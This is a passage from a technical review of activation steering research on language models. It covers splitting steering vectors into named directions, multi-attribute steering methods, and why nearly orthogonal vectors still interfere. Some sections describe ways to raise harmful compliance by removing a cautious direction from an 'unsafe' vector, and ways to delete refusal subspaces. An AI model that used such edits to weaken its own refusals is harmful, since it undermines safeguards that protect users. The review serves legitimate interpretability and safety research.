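| Medical | Llama, 75% | 0.143 | 0.406 (4) | 0.389 (2) | 0.325 (1) |
| Unsafe | Qwen, 50% | 0.504 | 0.438 (7) | 0.549 (2) | 0.384 (7) |
| Unsafe | Qwen, 75% | 0.241 | 0.423 (5) | 0.230 (1) | 0.446 (4) |
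| Unsafe | Llama, 50% | 0.193 | 0.551 (6) | 0.276 (2) | 0.373 (4) |
| Unsafe | Llama, 75% | 0.155 | 0.291 (4) | – | 0.385 (1) |

The autoencoder's directions were more consistent than the averaged vector in seven of the eight cases. In the eighth, the averaged vector mostly evoked a single topic, cyberattacks. The filter accounts for some of this advantage, since even the random differences that passed it were usually more consistent than the averaged vector. But only 13 random differences passed, compared with 36 of the autoencoder's directions, so the autoencoder is better at producing usable candidates.

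Sparsity seems to matter less than one might expect. SVD scored higher than the autoencoder in five of the eight cases, although it had twice as many candidates because the researchers tried both signs of each direction. The autoencoder outperformed SVD with larger dictionaries. On the unsafe contrast at Qwen's middle layer, 128 autoencoder features gave 33 surviving directions with a consistency of 0.559, while 128 singular vectors gave 11 with a consistency of 0.348.

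The researchers also measured distinctness by comparing how different directions shifted the meaning of the responses. One direction's shifts on different instructions were much more similar to each other than to another direction's shifts. This is encouraging, but it was partly guaranteed because the judges had been told to discard overlapping concepts during filtering. Hiramatsu and colleagues don't claim that the directions are perpendicular. The decomposition also isn't unique, since a second training run on the medical contrast found six usable directions instead of four at the middle layer of Qwen, though they covered similar themes.

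The names also depend on very strong steering. To find them, the researchers added vectors 80–100% as long as a typical activation. That is four to five times the relative size at which Raj measured side effects, and some of the responses were gibberish. A direction may do something different at the strengths people normally use.

### Removing a named direction

Hiramatsu and colleagues then edited the averaged vector from the unsafe contrast. This vector should make a model more willing to give unsafe answers, but it hardly did. In every case, at least one of the 16 directions made the model more cautious, so the vector seemed to contain parts with opposing effects. The researchers projected out one cautious direction, restored the vector's length, and measured harmful compliance on a benchmark scored from 0 to 1.

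At the middle layer of Qwen, the score was 0.018 without steering, 0.057 with the original vector and 0.352 with the edited one. At the middle layer of Llama, the corresponding scores were 0.015, 0.014 and 0.084. At the deeper layers, editing raised the score by at most 0.026. A second training run gave similar results at the middle layers, where the score rose from 0.096 to 0.373 in Qwen and from 0.032 to 0.106 in Llama.

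The Qwen result is good evidence that a named direction can strongly affect what a vector does. But like the CAST experiments, this one has no random control. The closest comparison is with SVD, where removing its own cautious direction raised the score only to 0.107.

The edit improved the vector's intended effect, but the researchers didn't test whether it also reduced side effects, since they didn't measure fluency or accuracy on other tasks. The cautious direction is probably a nuisance component, because unsafe answers are often about illegal activities and text on that subject often includes warnings. Several other named directions, such as cyberattacks and human trafficking, are also just topics that were more common in the unsafe set. Xenos and colleagues tested CCS on a confound planted in advance, but nobody has done this for the dictionary method.

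### Recognizing a task and learning it

*Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components*, by Horiba, Cho and Yakoh (2026), uses a different method to split a task vector into three named parts. A model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. A task vector is the average activation at the end of prompts with such examples, or with an instruction, minus the average for the same questions alone. The task recognition part makes the model choose among the permitted labels, the task learning part makes it favor the right label, and the residual is everything else.

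The researchers don't need an autoencoder, because the model's output layer already has a direction for each word. Moving an activation along that direction raises the word's score. Suppose the labels are "positive" and "negative", with output directions p and q. The recognition direction is p + q, which raises the scores of both labels. The learning direction is p − q when "positive" is correct and q − p when "negative" is. The researchers project the task vector onto these directions, weighting errors by how much they would change the label probabilities.

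They tested the parts separately on two tasks with two labels each. Steering with the recognition part strongly changed the model's preference for the labels over other words but hardly affected its choice between them. The learning part did change that choice, though it also affected the preference for labels. This test is more direct than those applied to most of the methods above, because it measures both what each part changes and what it doesn't.

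Next, the researchers kept the residual fixed and searched for the best amounts of the other two parts, always adding a vector of the same length as the activation. Across two Llama models and four classification tasks, the adjusted vectors did better than the originals on new examples in all 16 comparisons. Accuracy rose by an average of 42.6 points for vectors from instructions and 7.7 points for vectors from examples. These gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the layer that was best for the adjusted vector and tested the original vector at the same layer. On one task, the original vector's accuracy at that layer was 0%, so much of the improvement must have come from getting the model to answer with a label at all.

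Rescaling parts along random directions also helped. It did much less for vectors from instructions, but was closer for vectors from examples.

Adding a multiple of p − q at the last layer makes the model lean toward "positive" on every input, including those where "negative" is correct. A fixed "task learning" vector can therefore add a preference for one label, like the one Yuan and Vlachos found, but not knowledge of the task. This may be why the best settings in the researchers' examples used a lot of the recognition part and little of the learning part.

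The recognition part isn't task-general in the sense used here either, because the same method gives a different direction for each task's set of labels. Finding a task-general component would require comparing these directions, and the residuals, across tasks.

### What one contrast can reveal

A dictionary learned from a single contrast has a more basic limitation. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) make it precise in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*. They also train autoencoders on differences between activations, and they prove when the learned concepts must match the true ones, apart from their order and scale. The proof assumes that concepts correspond to fixed directions that add together, and that each concept sometimes stays constant while the others change.

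Suppose each difference has the form dᵢ = xᵢb + yᵢg, where b is the behavior and g is a task-general direction. If yᵢ is always twice xᵢ, then dᵢ = xᵢ(b + 2g), and a single feature along b + 2g fits every example exactly. A judge would name that feature after the behavior, and no amount of data from this contrast could separate b from g. If yᵢ varies independently of xᵢ, the autoencoder can give g its own feature. If g contributes equally to both sides of every pair, it cancels and never enters the dictionary.

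Joshi and colleagues measured how well their features matched known concepts, with 1 meaning a perfect match. On simple word pairs with correlated concepts, their method scored 0.90, compared with 0.58 for Gemma Scope. On real data, it scored 0.71 for sycophancy and 0.62 for refusal, while classifiers trained with the correct labels scored 1.00 and 0.90. Steering Vector Dissection works with messier differences and has no such guarantee.

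Steering with a feature that matches one concept perfectly may still affect other concepts. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested autoencoders on two small models, using generated sentences with known tense, voice, sentiment and subject area. Most features responded to only one of the four concepts, but steering with a concept's best feature often changed several. Hiramatsu and colleagues avoid part of this problem by naming directions according to their effects. However, their consistency test checks only the most prominent effect, so a direction that adds medical terms and also ruins arithmetic would still seem to affect only medical content.

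Named parts therefore can't identify a task-general component by themselves. Whether a direction is task-general depends on whether the model uses it on other tasks, and the dictionary was built without data from other tasks. "Frames the topic in terms of research studies" could describe a direction that the model uses only in medical answers or one that it needs whenever it weighs evidence. The filter makes the problem worse by discarding directions that seem irrelevant to the positive dataset, which are the first places to look for a component that the behavior doesn't need.

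Still, a small dictionary makes the missing test practical because it reduces the vector to 16 candidate directions. A researcher could steer with each one at equal length, including those the filter rejected, and measure accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K. Directions that lower accuracy on both benchmarks but barely change the intended behavior would be good ones to remove, whether or not anyone can name them.

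## Training shared and private parts together

Most of the methods above look for an unwanted part of a steering vector and subtract it. Other methods keep the directions that several behaviors share and learn how to use them. These methods often do better than ones that don't keep shared directions, which suggests that the shared directions are not just contamination. However, "shared" means something different in most of these experiments than in the mixture hypothesis.

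### How MSRS divides the space

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Subspace Representation Steering for Attribute Alignment in Large Language Models*, steer several attributes at once, such as truthfulness and freedom from social bias. Their method, multi-subspace representation steering (MSRS), builds on representation fine-tuning (ReFT), which edits an activation h only inside a small subspace:

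h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh).

The rows of R are a few perpendicular unit vectors. Rh gives the current coordinates of the activation h along these vectors, and Wh + b gives the new ones. The edit replaces the old coordinates with the new ones and leaves the rest of h unchanged. Training sets R, W and b.

When several attributes train the same subspace, they can interfere. MSRS therefore plans a shared subspace and a private one for each attribute:

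1. Average the activations over each attribute's examples, put the averages side by side in a table, and take its SVD.
2. Keep the fewest leading directions whose singular values add up to at least 60% of the total. These span the shared subspace.
3. For each attribute in turn, project the shared subspace and all earlier private subspaces out of its examples' activations. Run an SVD on the remainder and keep its main directions.

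The sizes depend on the data, so an attribute whose examples vary along more directions gets a larger private subspace. The total was 8 directions for two attributes, 12 for three and 24 for ten.

This differs from JIVE's shared variation because the SVD ranks directions by strength without checking that every attribute uses them. The averages are also raw, with no mean or negative examples subtracted, and Jorgensen and colleagues found that such averages consist largely of an offset common to all text. Suppose two attributes' averages have the same length and a cosine of 0.9. The singular values are then proportional to √1.9 and √0.1, so the first makes up 81% of their sum. The shared subspace is a single direction, the model's average activation on these examples. The order of the attributes also matters, because if the first two both use a direction that the shared subspace lacks, it goes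 to the first.

The planned directions guide training, but R can depart from them. MSRS minimizes the error on the training answers plus two penalties, one for moving R away from the planned directions and one for using another attribute's private subspace.

To choose between subspaces, a small network reads each token's activation and produces weights m(h) between 0 and 1. The edit becomes

h′ = h + Rᵀ diag(m(h))(Wh + b − Rh).

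In the default version, each subspace has one weight. During training, the second penalty pulls the weights toward 1 for the shared subspace and the relevant private one, and toward 0 for the others. The network can then use the activation alone to select subspaces, without an attribute label. In the standard setting, the method edits only the last five tokens.

### What MSRS gained

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B Instruct, in percent. MC1 is the share of TruthfulQA questions on which the model gives the correct answer the highest probability, and MC2 is the total probability it gives to the true answers. BBQ tests for social bias, Alpaca compares the model's responses to instructions with an older model's responses, and the last column scores refusal of harmful requests. ITI steers selected attention heads. CS-ReFT and MAT-STEER use orthogonality constraints to keep attributes apart.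 CS-ReFT gives each attribute a private subspace of equal size but has no shared subspace.

| Method | MC1 | MC2 | BBQ | Alpaca wins | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 27.5 | 45.6 | 60.8 | 12 | 49.1 |
| Examples in the prompt | 28.4 | 46.2 | 61.9 | 27 | 52.1 |
| CAA | 28.4 | 47.6 | 62.9 | 29 | 49.3 |
| ITI | 36.5 | 54.3 | 61.2 | 23 | 28.0 |
| ReFT | 29.6 | 49.5 | 63.7 | 30 | 45.1 |
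| CS-ReFT | 34.8 | 53.2 | 64.1 | 21 | 51.4 |
| MAT-STEER | 29.3 | 49.7 | 62.2 | 14 | 42.0 |
| MSRS | 34.9 | 56.3 | 64.5 | 36 | 52.9 |

MSRS is best in four of the five columns and avoids the severe trade-offs of ITI, which improves truthfulness but greatly reduces refusal. Some margins are tiny, though. On BBQ, MSRS leads the next-best method by 0.4 points on Llama and 0.1 on Qwen2, and trails CAA by 0.2 on Mistral. The MC2 score is also uncertain, because the paper's comparison of layers reports 52.7 for the same model and layer, which would put MSRS behind ITI.

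Jiang and colleagues report headline gains over the unsteered model of 13 percentage points on TruthfulQA, 4 on BBQ, 3.8 on HellaSwag and 4.9 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. The gains vary widely. Across the three models in the main results, the two TruthfulQA scores rose by 7 to 16 points and BBQ by 0.8 to 3.7. The headline HellaSwag and GLUE figures are for Llama alone. Qwen2 gained 0.4 and 0.7 points on these benchmarks, and Mistral gained 1.2 and 2.6. In a breakdown of six GLUE tasks, Llama gained only 3.2 points, compared with 3.1 for ordinary ReFT.

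Average MMLU accuracy hardly changed, rising by 0.2 points on Llama and 0.7 on Qwen2 and falling by 0.5 on Mistral. Mistral lost accuracy in 10 of 17 subject areas, including 11 points in engineering. The subject scores for steered Llama are almost identical to those for steered Qwen2, which looks like a copying error. All the general benchmarks use multiple-choice questions or similar short judgments, and Raj found much larger losses on GSM8K than on such questions. Jiang and colleagues used GSM8K only as an attribute to improve, so their results don't show that steering toward another attribute preserves arithmetic ability.

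### What happens without the shared subspace

Jiang and colleagues also varied the size of the shared subspace while keeping the total number of directions fixed. Models with a shared subspace did better than models with only private ones. Performance was best when about 30% of 8 directions or 20% of 12 were shared, which is two or three directions in both cases. A larger shared subspace lowered performance because it left less room for the private ones.

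This supports keeping some shared directions, but a second experiment suggests that the results are noisy or that the method differs from its description. Jiang and colleagues changed the 60% threshold and retrained the model for truthfulness and bias. A threshold of 40% gave an average score of 48.8, and 50% gave 51.4. But two attributes give only two singular values, and the larger is always at least half of the total, so both thresholds should select the same single direction. If they did, the 2.6-point difference is random variation between training runs, and the benefit of the shared subspace could also be partly random.

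Sharing a subspace also doesn't seem to improve results much for each attribute. The average TruthfulQA score was 36.6% without steering, 43.5% when MSRS trained truthfulness alone, 43.1% with one other attribute and 36.9% with nine others. Similarly, the GSM8K score rose from 70.3% to 75.2% alone but was 70.1% with nine others. Jiang and colleagues think that dominant attributes take over the shared subspace. That is plausible, but the number of directions per attribute also fell from 4 to 2.4, which could also explain the lower scores.

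### JIVEAdapter

Researchers have tested the same idea on changes to a model's weights. A low-rank adapter leaves a large weight matrix W frozen and trains a small correction to it, built from only a few directions. *JIVEAdapter* trains corrections for several tasks together. In the notation of JIVE, the correction for task t is

ΔW_t = J + A_t,

where J is the same for every task and A_t is private. Examples from every task update J, but only examples from task t update A_t.

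JIVEAdapter keeps the shared and private parts distinct by projecting J's output directions out of each A_t whenever it uses that A_t. As in JIVE, the private parts don't have to be perpendicular to each other, but they overlapped very little after training.

The tests used DeBERTaV3-base, a small language model, on GLUE and its harder successor SuperGLUE. The table gives average scores after training on all eight tasks of a benchmark together. HydraLoRA and MTL-LoRA also combine shared and task-specific weights, but without the orthogonality constraint. JIVEAdapter sets the number of directions either by dropping the least important ones during training or by using JIVE's permutation test before training.

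| Method | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| HydraLoRA | 88.80 | 82.24 |
| MTL-LoRA | 88.42 | 81.02 |
| JIVEAdapter, by importance | 89.07 | 81.21 |
| JIVEAdapter, by permutation test | 88.54 | 82.06 |

JIVEAdapter has two versions, each better on one of the two benchmarks, and the main comparison uses the better version for each. All the results come from one random seed, so differences of a few tenths of a point are weak evidence that one method is better. JIVEAdapter appears to match the other two methods with about half as many trained weights per task.

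Sharing seems to help on SuperGLUE, where joint training averaged 82.06, compared with 78.65 for separate JIVEAdapters for each task. On GLUE, joint training was slightly worse, at 89.07 compared with 89.44. With eight directions per task on SuperGLUE, the average was 80.9 with two shared directions, 82.3 with four and 82.1 with six, so sharing too few directions hurt more than sharing too many.

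The shared part can also help with new tasks, but usually not by itself. The researchers left out one SuperGLUE task at a time, froze the J learned from the others, and trained a new private part, which gave an average score of 81.8 on the omitted tasks. When they instead reused the private part of the most similar task and adjusted only its strengths, the average fell to 70.6. For five genres of text in a single inference task, reusing a private part worked about as well as training a new one (89.3 compared with 89.4).

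### Splitting finished weight changes

*Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2025) splits existing weight changes into shared and unique parts. Its task vectors are the differences between a model's weights after and before training on a task, unlike the activation task vectors of Horiba and colleagues. The method finds the subspace of output directions that each task vector uses and multiplies the projectors onto these subspaces. With two tasks, the eigenvalues of the product are the squared cosines of the principal angles between the subspaces. A direction counts as shared if its eigenvalue exceeds 0.85, which corresponds to an angle below about 23°. Projecting a task vector onto the shared directions gives its shared part, and the remainder is its unique part. The two parts can then be scaled separately.

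In a test with artificial matrices, the method exactly recovered 100 known shared directions when there was no noise. With moderate noise, the average error stayed below 30°. An error of 30° is still substantial for cleaning a vector, because projecting out a direction that far off leaves half the length of the component it should remove.

Their toxicity experiment most closely resembles cleaning a steering vector. They trained Llama 2 7B on toxic text, computed the task vector and subtracted it from the original weights to make the model less toxic. They then removed what the toxic vector shared with versions of the model trained on other material, such as physics problems, clinical notes and general instructions, and subtracted only the unique part. The last column of the table averages accuracy on GSM8K, MMLU, a set of hard reasoning tasks and a multilingual question-answering test. It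 has two values for the unique part because they built a separate toxic vector from each toxicity dataset.

| Version | Toxicity (ToxiGen) | Toxicity (RealToxicityPrompts) | Unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Whole toxic vector subtracted | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Unique part subtracted | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2 / 34.7 |
| Model Surgery | 39.9 | 5.2 | 34.9 |

Subtracting only the unique part lowered scores on the unrelated tasks by 1.2 to 1.7 points, compared with 4.4 for subtracting the whole vector. It also reduced toxicity much more. (The "47%" reduction in the abstract is 47 points, from 79.1 to 32.1.) MMLU still fell by about 2 points, and Model Surgery, an earlier method that edits selected weights, preserved performance on the unrelated tasks slightly better.

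Damirchi and colleagues also found that comparing the toxic vector with more models better protected accuracy on unrelated tasks as they increased the strength. Accuracy fell fastest when they used only two chat models for comparison. This is good evidence that a component shared with unrelated tasks can cause side effects. A control that removes an equally large part of the toxic vector at random would make the test even better.

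### When the shared part is the useful part

In the same paper's image experiments, the shared parts were more useful than the unique parts. Damirchi and colleagues combined task vectors from several image datasets to classify images from a held-out dataset. The original vectors averaged 58.3% accuracy, their unique parts 55.3% and their shared parts 61.5%. Part of this advantage may come from tuning, because they extracted a shared part from every pair of vectors, which gave them many more strengths to adjust. In a simpler test, they added a single part shared by three large image datasets to the model. This improved accuracy on a fourth dataset by just over half a percentage point, while the unique parts had almost no effect.

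Studies of model merging, which combines several trained models into one, also support keeping the shared part. Wang, Zou and Li (2026), in *Separating Common and Unique Directions for Model Merging*, call a direction common if the tasks' weight changes are about equally strong along it. Their method merges the common parts and adds the unique parts back at a reduced strength β. It improved results for 42 of 44 combinations of model and merging method. Image models and small text classifiers did best with β near zero. Language models usually did best with β between 0.2 and 0.5, so they benefited from keeping some of the unique part too.

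The number of tasks also matters. In *No Task Left Behind*, Marczak, Magistri and colleagues (2025) merged image models and found that a common subspace was enough for 8 tasks. With 20 tasks, the common subspace alone scored up to 2.8 points lower than a mixture of common and task-specific directions. The best mixture was about 80% common.

These results are consistent if the value of the shared part depends on which tasks share it and what the researcher wants to do. In the merging and image experiments, the shared part is a change that training made for several tasks, and the goal is to do well on such tasks, so it isn't surprising that this part helps. In the toxicity experiment, the other tasks are unrelated to the goal, and changing what they share with the toxic vector does harm. The task-general component of a steering vector resembles the toxicity case. MSRS is closer to the merging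 and image experiments, because its shared subspace comes only from the attributes it is meant to improve. Its success therefore doesn't show that a steering vector should keep the directions it shares with arithmetic or translation.

### What carries over to steering vectors

The need to choose comparison tasks carefully does carry over. A component that a flattery vector shares with other social behaviors may be useful for flattery, while one shared with arithmetic is a better candidate for removal. The toxicity results suggest that a wide range of comparison tasks works better than a few similar ones.

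Another is to give the shared part its own strength instead of assuming that it has to go. Write the steering vector as u + βs, where s is the shared part and u the rest. Setting β = 1 gives the original vector and β = 0 the fully projected one. To first order, the capability lost per unit of intended behavior is

(d_u + βd_s) / (b_u + βb_s),

where d_u and d_s are the capability losses from the two parts, and b_u and b_s their effects on the behavior. As β changes, this ratio always moves in the same direction, given by the sign of d_sb_u − d_ub_s, as long as the vector still promotes the behavior. With weak steering and one capability to protect, the best β between 0 and 1 is therefore at one end of the range. An intermediate value can win only if curvature matters or if different capabilities favor different ends. A researcher could start by comparing β = 0 and β = 1 at equal behavioral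 effect.

The usefulness of a trained shared part doesn't imply that the shared part of a difference-in-means vector is useful. If MSRS or JIVEAdapter starts with a shared direction that hurts the training tasks, gradient descent can change it or reduce its effect. Gradient descent doesn't correct a difference-in-means vector, so its shared part may help, do harm or have no effect. Damirchi and colleagues and the merging studies fall between these cases because they compute their splits without further training, but from trained weights, which are likely to contain changes that helped with some task.

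Contaminated examples may also affect training less than they affect averaging. Jiang and colleagues mixed examples of helpfulness, their target, with examples of coherence. Even when 55% of the examples were about coherence, the learned subspace's overlap with the coherence subspace was less than 0.62 times its overlap with the helpfulness subspace. The gain in helpfulness collapsed only when the share of coherence examples reached about 61%. If the two attributes had perpendicular difference-in-means vectors of equal length, averaging the 55% mixture would give a vector whose coherence part was 1.2 times as long as its helpfulness part. But they didn't compare training with averaging on these mixtures.

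MSRS can also raise a shared coordinate on one input, lower it on another, or leave it almost unchanged when the weight is near zero. A fixed steering vector pushes every input the same way, so a shared direction that is useful in MSRS could still be harmful in a fixed vector.

However, *ORBIT* (2026) points out that learned methods such as MSRS need retraining whenever the set of attributes changes. Training each attribute separately would avoid this, but *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) explains that it can fail. A gate (a small network that controls how strongly to steer) trained this way learns from activations that no other attribute has altered, but is then used on activations that several others have changed. The paper therefore trains the gates together.

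As with CAST, joint training protects only what the loss measures. The MSRS loss has no term for unrelated abilities, so it doesn't penalize using a shared direction in a way that improves truthfulness but harms arithmetic.

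## Why nearly orthogonal directions still interfere

Many attempts to clean a steering vector find directions that other tasks or behaviors use and make the vector perpendicular (orthogonal) to them. Several experiments suggest that perpendicular directions often don't have separate effects, so this may not be enough.

### Five vectors with one common effect

In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) tried to control five traits of an AI agent: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, willingness to take risks, and deference to the user. The model, Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. For each trait, Yap encoded contrasting prompts with a sparse autoencoder and trained a linear classifier on the resulting features. Yap then passed the classifier's weights w through the autoencoder's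 decoder to get the steering vector, v = W_dec w.

Yap tested each vector on 50 scenarios in which the model could run code, search the web, read or write files, or ask the user a question. Without steering, 78% of the model's tool calls were questions to the user. With the autonomy vector at strength 2, questions fell from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario and other tool calls rose from 0.30 to 2.10. The rise in other tool calls had a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation) of 1.01, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.60 to 1.43. Fifty scenarios are enough to detect effects this large, but not to measure them precisely or to detect medium ones reliably.

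The table gives Cohen's d for every vector at strength 2. The last column is the share of tool calls that run code or write files, Yap's measure of risk-taking.

| Vector | Asks the user nothing | Other tool calls | Number of turns | Risky share of calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Tool use | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 | −0.52 | 0.47 |
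| Risk-taking | 1.29 | 0.26 | −0.49 | 0.40 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.65 |

All five vectors made the model ask the user less often, even the deference vector, which should have made it ask more often. Yap concludes that they all mainly change a single disposition to act rather than defer, although the largest cosine between any two is 0.086.

The evidence for this agency axis is weaker than it looks. A scenario in which the model does nothing counts as fully autonomous because the model asked no questions, and the persistence and risk vectors mostly suppressed tool calls. Their value of 1.29 is probably the highest possible. The other values in that column imply that the unsteered model asked nothing in 27 of the 50 scenarios, and a steered model that never asked would then score exactly 1.29. Yap's deference score is only the first column with its sign reversed. None of the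 35 steered conditions used a random vector, so we don't know how much any strong disturbance would reduce the number of questions.

The autonomy, tool-use and deference vectors seem to share a real effect, because all three significantly increased other tool calls, but they differed in the kind of action they produced. At the settings Yap considered best for comparing tools, 48% of calls under the autonomy vector ran code, while 88% of calls under the tool-use vector were web searches. However, these three vectors act at different layers, and Yap acknowledges that cosines between layers are hard to interpret. The only two vectors at the same layer are tool use and risk-taking, which have a cosine of −0.065.

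The agency axis could be a single direction in activation space even though the vectors are nearly perpendicular, contrary to what Yap also infers. Suppose two vectors of length 1 each have a component of 0.3 along the same direction and are otherwise perpendicular. Their cosine is only 0.09, but if agency depends on that direction alone, both vectors change agency equally. Projecting the direction out would shorten each vector by only about 5% and remove the whole common effect. Steering vectors with a small cosine can therefore still share a task-general component that causes most of their side effects.

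### Making the vectors exactly perpendicular

In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) test this more directly. They built vectors for the Big Five personality traits in two 8-billion-parameter models, then made the five vectors exactly perpendicular. They steered toward and away from each trait, and an AI judge rated all five traits on a scale from 1 to 5. The table averages the results over the five vectors. Each figure is the difference in ratings between steering toward and away from the trait, and the last column uses absolute values.

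| Model | Vectors | Intended trait | Most affected other trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 3.08 | 3.08 |
| Llama 3 8B | Perpendicular | 3.14 | 2.86 |
| Ministral 8B | Original | 2.40 | 2.62 |
| Ministral 8B | Perpendicular | 2.34 | 2.24 |

The largest side effect fell by only 7% in Llama and 15% in Ministral, and remained about as large as the intended effect. Fluency also seemed to fall, from 5.0 to about 4.4 when Llama was steered toward openness and from 3.8 to about 2.8 when it was steered away. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that the removed overlap helped the model write well. But they took the original fluency scores from their earlier work, so this comparison is less reliable than the one in the table.

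The side effects changed so little because the method makes the vectors perpendicular while moving them as little as possible. Two vectors 60° apart, for example, each rotate by 15°, so each keeps a cosine similarity of 0.97 with its original and should have nearly the same effects.

Some of the remaining side effects may also come from overlap between the traits themselves. A response that sounds more open to new experiences may well sound more outgoing and less anxious too, and a judge would reasonably change all three ratings. No cleaning method could separate those traits without changing how the model expresses them.

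Choosing a layer where two vectors are perpendicular isn't a reliable solution either. *ORBIT* found that the same two CAA vectors could be nearly perpendicular at one layer and strongly opposed at another. Changing the layer therefore changes both the angle and the pattern of interference.

Some evidence suggests that nearly perpendicular vectors can also be nearly independent. *PERSONA* (2026) held one personality vector fixed, varied another, and found only small, statistically insignificant effects on the first trait at several layers. Its vectors were already approximately perpendicular, so the result doesn't show that making other vectors perpendicular will make them independent.

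### How later layers combine perpendicular inputs

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, x and y, and the later layers compute a behavior score of x + y. The steering vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but adding either one to the activation raises the score by 1. A steering vector leaves the score unchanged only if it is perpendicular to the score's gradient, (1, 1), and being perpendicular to another steering vector doesn't guarantee that.

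Some vectors for emergent misalignment clearly share components, but the vectors also interfere in ways that their geometry doesn't explain. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes it misbehave on unrelated topics. In a comparison of vectors from six versions of Llama 3.1 8B trained this way, the vectors from two separately trained medical models have a cosine similarity of 0.85, and those for risky financial and sports advice have a cosine similarity of 0.75. But the average medical vector is about 100° from the average of the vectors for profanity and malicious behavior, so the six vectors share no substantial component.

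The profanity and malice vectors nevertheless increased misalignment in models trained on bad advice. The bad-advice vectors had a much weaker effect on the profane and malicious models. Cosines can't predict this asymmetry, though some of it may arise because some models were easier to steer than others.

### Overlap and the model's final decision

To find a better predictor of interference, Sharma and colleagues studied five kinds of requests that a model might refuse: harmful, copyright-infringing, sexual, deceptive, and otherwise against policy. For each request, they recorded the difference between the model's activations when told to comply and when told to follow its safety policies. They used the main directions of variation in these differences as the refusal subspace for each kind of request.

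They also measured how strongly the model favored refusal over compliance:

μ = log P(REFUSE) − log P(COMPLY).

The two main directions whose coordinates correlated most strongly with μ formed a decision subspace. After it was projected out, the refusal subspaces still overlapped. The average squared cosine of their principal angles was 0.67 in Llama 3 8B, 0.27 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.33 in Mistral 7B, compared with about 0.0005 for random subspaces.

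On average, deleting the subspace for one kind of refusal changed μ on the other kinds 91–96% as much as on its own kind. The effects weren't symmetric. In Gemma 2 9B, deleting the subspace for deceptive requests strongly affected refusals of harmful and sexual requests, but the reverse deletions had much less effect. Across pairs and layers, overlap correlated with the size of the effect at about 0.35 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.21 in Gemma 3 27B, so it explained at most 12% of the variance. Mistral Small 24B showed a different pattern. Overlap mattered most when the deleted subspace was also close to the decision subspace.

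This result is less surprising given that Sharma and colleagues measured overlap after removing the decision directions, but ran the deletion experiments on the original subspaces, which still contained them. If all five subspaces contain a direction that separates refusal from compliance, deleting any one subspace will affect every kind of refusal, however little the subspaces otherwise overlap.

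Deleting random subspaces had 147 to 319 times less effect. Sharma and colleagues matched these subspaces by number of dimensions and layer, but not by how much of the activation each deletion removed. As in DecodeShare, the comparison is weak if the random deletions removed less. Still, the results fit the idea that distinct behaviors interfere because they depend on the same final decision.

### Forecasting side effects from ordinary text

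The method of Ong and colleagues accounts for the later layers by learning how an activation changes as it passes through the model. It learned from 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered responses per model, whereas measuring the side effects directly took about 128,000 steered responses. The table gives rank correlations between predicted and measured side effects for steering vectors left out of the fitting. It includes only behaviors that a linear probe could detect fairly well in ordinary text.

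| Prediction based on | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between steering vectors | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Steering vector and probe, without the later layers | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Steering vector, learned map and probe | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Actual activation change and probe | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Agreement between repeated measurements | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

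Modeling the later layers helps, but the forecasts remain far less accurate than repeated measurements would allow. The predictions improved in only one of the three models even when they used the activation changes measured during steering. Most of the remaining error therefore seems to come from the probes. A direction that detects a behavior in ordinary text may not reliably indicate what changes that behavior. Yap similarly found that the risk-taking classifier was as accurate as the tool-use classifier, but its vector failed to produce the intended behavior.

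Ong and colleagues predicted a steering vector's largest side effects more accurately when they ignored the vector itself and ranked behaviors by how much other vectors had changed them on average. Some behaviors are apparently easy to disturb, so even after one vector is cleaned, other vectors may still change them.

Random directions changed the judge's scores by only about 0.007 points on a four-point scale, while the typical significant side effect was 0.20–0.25 points. So most side effects depend on which direction is used.

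Ong and colleagues also found no positive correlation between a vector's cosine with the refusal direction and its effect on refusal. This conflicts with Li and colleagues, who found a strong relationship between that cosine and harmful compliance. The two teams used different models, behaviors and prompts, so the cosine may be a useful warning in some settings and misleading in others.

### Redirected attention

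As *Don't Lose Focus* shows, later computation can also turn a steering vector into a loss of capability by redirecting attention. A head's score for token j is q·kⱼ / √d, where q is the query, kⱼ the token's key and d the number of dimensions in the head. Adding a steering vector r to the query at strength λ changes that score by

λ r·kⱼ / √d.

The head then converts the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. Raising every score equally doesn't change the weights, so only differences between scores matter. The difference between the scores of tokens a and b changes by λ r·(kₐ − k_b)/√d. If a head gives 80% of its attention to one token and 20% to another, reducing the difference between their scores by about 1.4 leaves them with 50% each.

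In ordinary tasks, fewer than 30 tokens out of about 250 received 80% of a head's attention. Steering often shifted attention from these tokens to the others. For example, when steered toward power-seeking, the model wrote that a math problem didn't give the price of a pizza, although the prompt stated it.

Making the steering vector perpendicular to all the main differences between keys protects capability but largely eliminates the steering, even when the removed directions account for only 20% of the variation in the keys. Steering a query works by redirecting attention, so removing every shift in attention also removes the intended one.

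The paper's method, SKOP, removes only the part that moves attention away from important tokens:

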